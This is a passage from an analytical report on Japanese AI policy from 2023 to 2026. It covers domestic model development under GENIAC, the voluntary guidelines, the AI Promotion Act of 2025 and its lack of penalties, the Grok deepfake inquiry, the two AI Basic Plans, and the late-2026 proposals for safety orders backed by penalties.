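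Draft rules for the exception had appeared by October 2026. Companies would have to disclose each data-sharing deal, naming both parties, on a web page that search engines can read, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*. Journalists and patient groups could then see who is sharing data with whom. A patient could learn that a hospital had shared records with a developer, but not necessarily whether their own record was included.

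### What the supported developers built

According to Akimoto, GENIAC's best-known result is a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that a developer trained from scratch and that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. This shows that a Japanese team with subsidised compute could match a leading American model in one language. However, GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the American companies have replaced it several times since. Akimoto did not say which tests the comparison used.

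Researchers working with the National Institute of Informatics built a larger model, with about 172 billion parameters, and released it to the public. The Cabinet Office compared its size to that of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Such a project is valuable partly because people who build a model from scratch learn to understand failures that customers of a foreign service never see.

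Later GENIAC projects were more specialised, and included models for self-driving cars, drug discovery, customer support and simultaneous interpreting. The ministry described the first round as basic training for developers, but by the second it asked for models that could lead to products.

### Domestic models or foreign ones

The economy ministry's case for domestic AI starts with the "digital deficit", which is how much more Japan pays for foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own abroad. In *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について*, the ministry (経済産業省, 2024) put the deficit at 5.4 trillion yen for 2023 and warned that Japan could become completely dependent on foreign AI. The deficit reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and Akimoto's presentation included a warning that it could grow to about 10 trillion by 2030, more than the country pays for crude oil.

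This argument is weaker than it looks, because the deficit also includes online advertising, licence fees for films and music, and consulting, which a Japanese language model would not replace. Even with domestic computing power, Japan would depend on foreign technology, because the new cloud services that Akimoto listed run on Nvidia processors.

The economic benefits also come mostly from using AI. Akimoto cited an estimate that generative AI could add about 149 trillion yen of output in Japan by improving work across industries. Japan could get most of that gain with foreign models. But Japanese companies have been slow to adopt generative AI. In a 2024 survey, 55.2% used it at work, compared with 90.6% in the United States and 95.8% in China. A government concerned only with growth might spend less on developing models and more on helping small companies use existing ones.

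Security is a better reason for developing AI in Japan. A foreign government or company could restrict access to a model, leaving a hospital or ministry that relied on it without a quick substitute. Some confidential data also should not leave the country. These reasons justify keeping a domestic capability for important uses, which is much cheaper than trying to match the American developers in every area.

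The government has moved towards this narrower aim. In the AI Basic Plan of July 2026, it called for an "open" form of AI sovereignty, in which Japan works with friendly countries but can keep strategic systems running if others cut off supply. It also named compute, data and stable electricity as national foundations. In its slides on the plan, the Cabinet Office says Japan should concentrate on AI for particular industries and on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. In some specialised tasks, relatively small models have outperformed large commercial ones. The bank MUFG and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI are testing a system that analyses loan applications and drafts the documents for approval.

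Japan chose physical AI because of its strength in industrial robots, but the Cabinet Office's comparison of nine leading humanoid robots includes none from Japan. Five are from the United States, three from China and one from Norway. Toyota has already introduced one of the American robots at its manufacturing operations in Canada.

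## From voluntary guidelines to the AI Promotion Act of 2025

The government first dealt with the risks of generative AI by applying existing laws. The "guardrails" of the 2023 edition were these laws and official guidance, and the ministries' main task was to explain how they applied. In June 2023 the personal data regulator warned businesses and public bodies to follow the data protection law when they used generative AI services. In March 2024 a culture agency panel set out its view of how copyright law applies to AI training and output, but like the regulator's warning, this did not change the law.

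The communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines cover everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. A company that trains a model is a developer, one that builds the model into a product is a provider, and a bank whose staff work with that product is a user. The ministries set ten common principles for all of them:

- human-centred AI
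- safety
- fairness
- privacy
- security
- transparency
- accountability
- education and literacy
- fair competition
- innovation

The ministries revised the guidelines in November 2024 and April 2025, much faster than the Diet usually amends a law. But a company does not break the law by ignoring the guidelines.

### The ruling party's proposal

The *AI White Paper 2024*, written by a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and dated 11 April 2024, accepted voluntary action as the basis of Japanese policy. But it called on the government to develop "the minimum necessary legal framework" for models with "extremely high risks". A group of volunteers from the team had already outlined such a law in February, under the working title "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI".

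The party's advice influenced government policy. The team wrote that the government had carried out most of its 2023 recommendations or was doing so. Several of its new recommendations appeared in the 2024 edition of the strategy less than eight weeks later, including a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, a central role for the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and wider promotion of the guidelines.

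In the 2024 Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government called voluntary action its basic approach and did not include a legal framework for the riskiest models. It promised to consider how to design the regulatory system in light of foreign laws and guidelines, and to open a study group on AI regulation that summer.

### Fifteen witnesses in three weeks

The study group first met on 2 August 2024, in summer as the government had promised. Yutaka Matsuo, who also chaired the AI Strategy Council, led the group, and J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, was his deputy. The other twelve members included lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser, and staff of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT.

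The group heard all fifteen witnesses between 23 August and 12 September. Nine were companies: Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT, the AI developers Preferred Networks and ABEJA, the education company Benesse, the delivery company Yamato and the bank SMBC. The others were two professors, a lawyer, a research network, a committee on technical standards and the city of Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance that March. No witness spoke for consumers, workers or artists, but the group held a public consultation before finishing its interim report on 4 February 2025.

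### Why the group preferred existing laws

The interim report published by the Cabinet Office includes a table that matches fourteen AI risks with the laws that already apply to them. For deepfakes, the report lists criminal law on defamation, obscenity and fraud, among other laws. For a self-driving car that injures someone, it lists vehicle safety and product liability law. It also describes real cases that fell under existing criminal law, including a computer virus written with generative AI and a scam that used an AI-generated woman.

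Some of the matches are weak. For cases where someone becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI system and dies by suicide, the group named only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which is mainly about public policy. The table lists "none" for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence.

The group also accepted that new penalties would make rules easier to enforce. But lawmakers have to define an offence precisely, which takes time, and the technology may have changed by the time they finish. The group also wrote that because Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously, a new regulation could make them hesitate more than necessary to develop or launch a service. It concluded that the state should regulate only where it could not expect companies to deal with a risk voluntarily.

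The argument about compliance is reasonable for a Japanese manufacturer with a cautious legal department, but much less convincing for foreign companies. The group noted that these companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and it wanted any rules to cover them too, partly because domestic companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

Public opinion was also against relying on existing law. In a seventeen-country survey that the group cited, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

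The group still saw a need for legislation, but for a narrower reason. Officials need information that only companies have to understand how those companies develop and use AI, or why an accident happened. The group therefore recommended a law under which the government could ask domestic and foreign companies to cooperate. It also wanted to give a central AI policy body a legal basis so that the body could require the ministries to work together.

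### What happened to the high-risk models

The study group described EU and US rules for the riskiest models but did not take up the ruling party's idea of a special law for them. The European Union places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order had required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but the president revoked it on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the group finished its work.

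The group doubted that size was the right test, because developers were producing powerful models that did not depend on scale. That is a good argument against a fixed threshold for computing power, but it doesn't show that the most capable models need no special rules. The group left the ministries responsible for security to do further work on the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

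### How the Act works

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) gives two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the new headquarters took effect on 1 September.

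The Act has 28 articles, most of them about what the state should do. It defines AI broadly, as technology that replaces human abilities to perceive, infer and judge, and has no risk categories.

The Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The ministers' council that had previously overseen AI policy also included the whole Cabinet, but the Chief Cabinet Secretary chaired it. The headquarters can require ministries, local governments and public agencies to submit documents and explanations. It can only request cooperation from others, including companies, and only when it has a particular need.

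The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which covers the government's AI measures, and the Prime Minister submits it to the Cabinet. The Act sets no fixed term for the plan, so the Cabinet can change it at any time.

Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the state to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice mainly means those of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

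Under Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, every business that develops, provides or intends to use AI "must" cooperate with government measures. This applies to a supermarket with a stock-forecasting system as well as to OpenAI. Researchers and citizens need only "endeavour" to cooperate. Article 7 also directs businesses to try to use AI actively, which shows how closely the drafters linked safety with promotion.

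Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI and analyses cases in which someone has harmed people's rights by using AI improperly or for a wrongful purpose. It then considers countermeasures and can give companies guidance and advice.

A company that refuses to answer questions under Article 16 breaches its duty under Article 7, but the Act provides no fines, orders or right to enter premises to enforce that duty. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working and take further measures if necessary, but sets no deadline.

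### Matching the 2025 edition to the Act

The Cabinet adopted the 2025 edition on 6 June, two days after the Act came into force. At the AI Strategy Council's 2 June meeting, the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, described the strategy's AI part as the groundwork for the Basic Plan, according to the council's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The headings of the 2025 edition follow the Act's chapter on basic measures, Articles 11 to 17, almost in order.

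| Heading in the 2025 edition | Article | Example of a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 11 | General-purpose foundation models and AI robots |
| Facilities and their shared use | 12 | Shared research data |
| Use of AI | None | AI in nursing care and farming, where workers are scarce |
| Appropriateness | 13 | Guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process |
| People and education | 14 and 15 | Training for people who manage organisations' data |
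| Surveys and research | 16 | Regular collection of information on big technology companies' safety measures |
| International cooperation | 17 | Help for other countries in building AI skills |

No article in that chapter corresponds to the heading on the use of AI. The closest provisions are earlier in the Act, where Article 4 commits the state to using AI in its own work and Article 7 encourages businesses to do so. The promised amendment to the personal data law, which the Cabinet Office put under the same heading, fits better with Article 10, on legislation and funding. The strategy also combines two articles, on skilled workers and on public education, under one heading.

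The promise to regularly collect information on big technology companies' safety measures is more specific than Article 16, which mentions neither regular collection nor any type of company. A communications ministry official told the council in writing that these inquiries should draw on companies' answers to the OECD questionnaire on the G7 code. Companies would then avoid answering the same questions twice, and the government would rely partly on their own accounts of their safety work.

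### The case for a law without penalties

At the 2 June meeting, one member of the AI Strategy Council, unnamed in the minutes, acknowledged that people had criticised the Act's weak enforcement but argued that this could be a strength. Authorities often hesitate to use a law with penalties when the facts are unclear. Without the threat of punishment, officials can ask questions early and companies can answer less defensively. The member suggested using the Act for problems that fall between ministries or in legal grey areas. Matsuo included this view in his summary of the discussion.

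Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba answered that if AI harmed people's rights or interests, the state would need to investigate under the Act and give the company guidance or advice where necessary. The study group had also argued that legal duties have some effect on companies even without penalties.

These arguments work best when a company cares about its reputation in Japan and the government wants to learn what went wrong. A bank that has used a biased hiring system would probably cooperate, since it also has to deal with its regulator. But the arguments don't cover what the government should do about a company that understands the complaint and ignores it. The possibility of penalties can also encourage cooperation, even if officials never impose them.

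### The Grok inquiry

Such a case arose within a few months. In January 2026, governments in several countries were taking action over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the AI service of Elon Musk's companies. Japan opened its own inquiry on 16 January, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security and AI strategy, said the government had asked X, the social media company that offers Grok, to make immediate improvements. X had not replied.

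In *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, Kwaak (2026) called the government's threat of "all possible measures" its sternest warning yet. It is unclear whether officials formally relied on Article 16, but the case fits it closely because people were using AI in a way that violated others' rights, and the government was asking a company to explain and correct the problem.

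Under the AI Promotion Act, the measures available after the request were guidance, advice and publicity. Anything stronger had to come from other laws, such as those on defamation, obscene material or child pornography. This fits the study group's plan to rely on existing law. However, those laws are better suited to punishing a person who makes or spreads an image than to changing how a developer designs a model.

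By the summer the government wanted to use the provision more actively. In the draft of the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office proposed carrying out research and studies under Article 16 "in a more agile manner", adding public advice services for people harmed by AI, and helping companies set up proper complaint procedures.

### Two Basic Plans in seven months

Ishiba had asked for the headquarters by autumn 2025, and for the guidelines and the first Basic Plan by winter. The government met these deadlines. The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

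The first plan, under the slogan "Japan Rebooted", aimed to make "trustworthy AI" a national strength. It set four lines of policy, which the second plan kept: using AI, developing it, making it more trustworthy and adapting society to it. The government started AI adoption among its own staff, and by June 2026 it was extending an AI system called GENAI to 180,000 public employees.

The government began revising the plan after only six months. The draft revision emphasised the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The second plan dealt mainly with AI agents. The Cabinet approved it on 14 July 2026, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported.

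The second plan is easier to check than the strategies in one respect. In the draft, the Cabinet Office named the ministries responsible for each specific measure and usually marked which would lead. But many measures still commit ministries only to "promote" or "consider" something.

The plan also covers unemployment, which officials had left out of the AI section in 2023. In the 2026 draft, the government promised to study the jobs that AI might replace or support, and to keep acting on the results. The labour ministry shares this task with the Cabinet Office.

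### The 2026 edition of the strategy

The yearly strategy continues alongside the Basic Plan. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) considered the new edition on 10 July 2026, four days before the Cabinet approved the second Basic Plan. The draft, *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), is the first under the seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which runs from fiscal 2026 to 2030. That plan's main goal is to raise Japan's world ranking in output of highly cited scientific papers from thirteenth to third within ten years.

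AI and advanced robots are one of seventeen technology areas in the 2026 edition and take up about two pages. They also belong to a smaller group of six "national strategic" areas, which the government will support from basic research to practical use. AI has a larger place in the chapter on science itself, where the government promises to:

- create 3,000 examples of AI use in research within three years
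- train at least 3,000 people over five years to make advanced use of AI in science
- increase the shared computing power for such research at least tenfold by fiscal 2030

These targets are far more precise than the AI commitments in the three earlier editions. They concern what researchers can do with AI. The government's detailed programme for AI governance is now in the Basic Plan, so a reader who follows only the yearly strategy will miss much of Japan's AI policy.

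### Penalties return

The government also promised in the second Basic Plan's draft to review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously". Within months, on 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a detailed draft proposal for changing the law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Companies with AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties.

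A government AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the maximum penalties for disobeying an order would be a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a prison term of one year. Officials could also inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The rules would cover foreign developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

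The fine is small for companies of that size. The right to inspect would be a bigger change, because the government currently needs a developer's consent to see how the developer tests and protects its models.

Like the ruling party team's proposal of April 2024, this one combines voluntary action for most of the industry with binding rules for a few powerful models. The working group would identify those models by performance, which avoids the study group's objection to measuring size. But performance is harder to define than the number of operations used in training, and companies will need to know in advance whether a model exceeds the threshold.

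The government is also returning to the question of who pays when AI causes damage, which it promised in the 2025 edition to study. A panel began discussing it in November 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Safety orders could prevent some accidents, but people who are harmed would still need liability rules to claim compensation.
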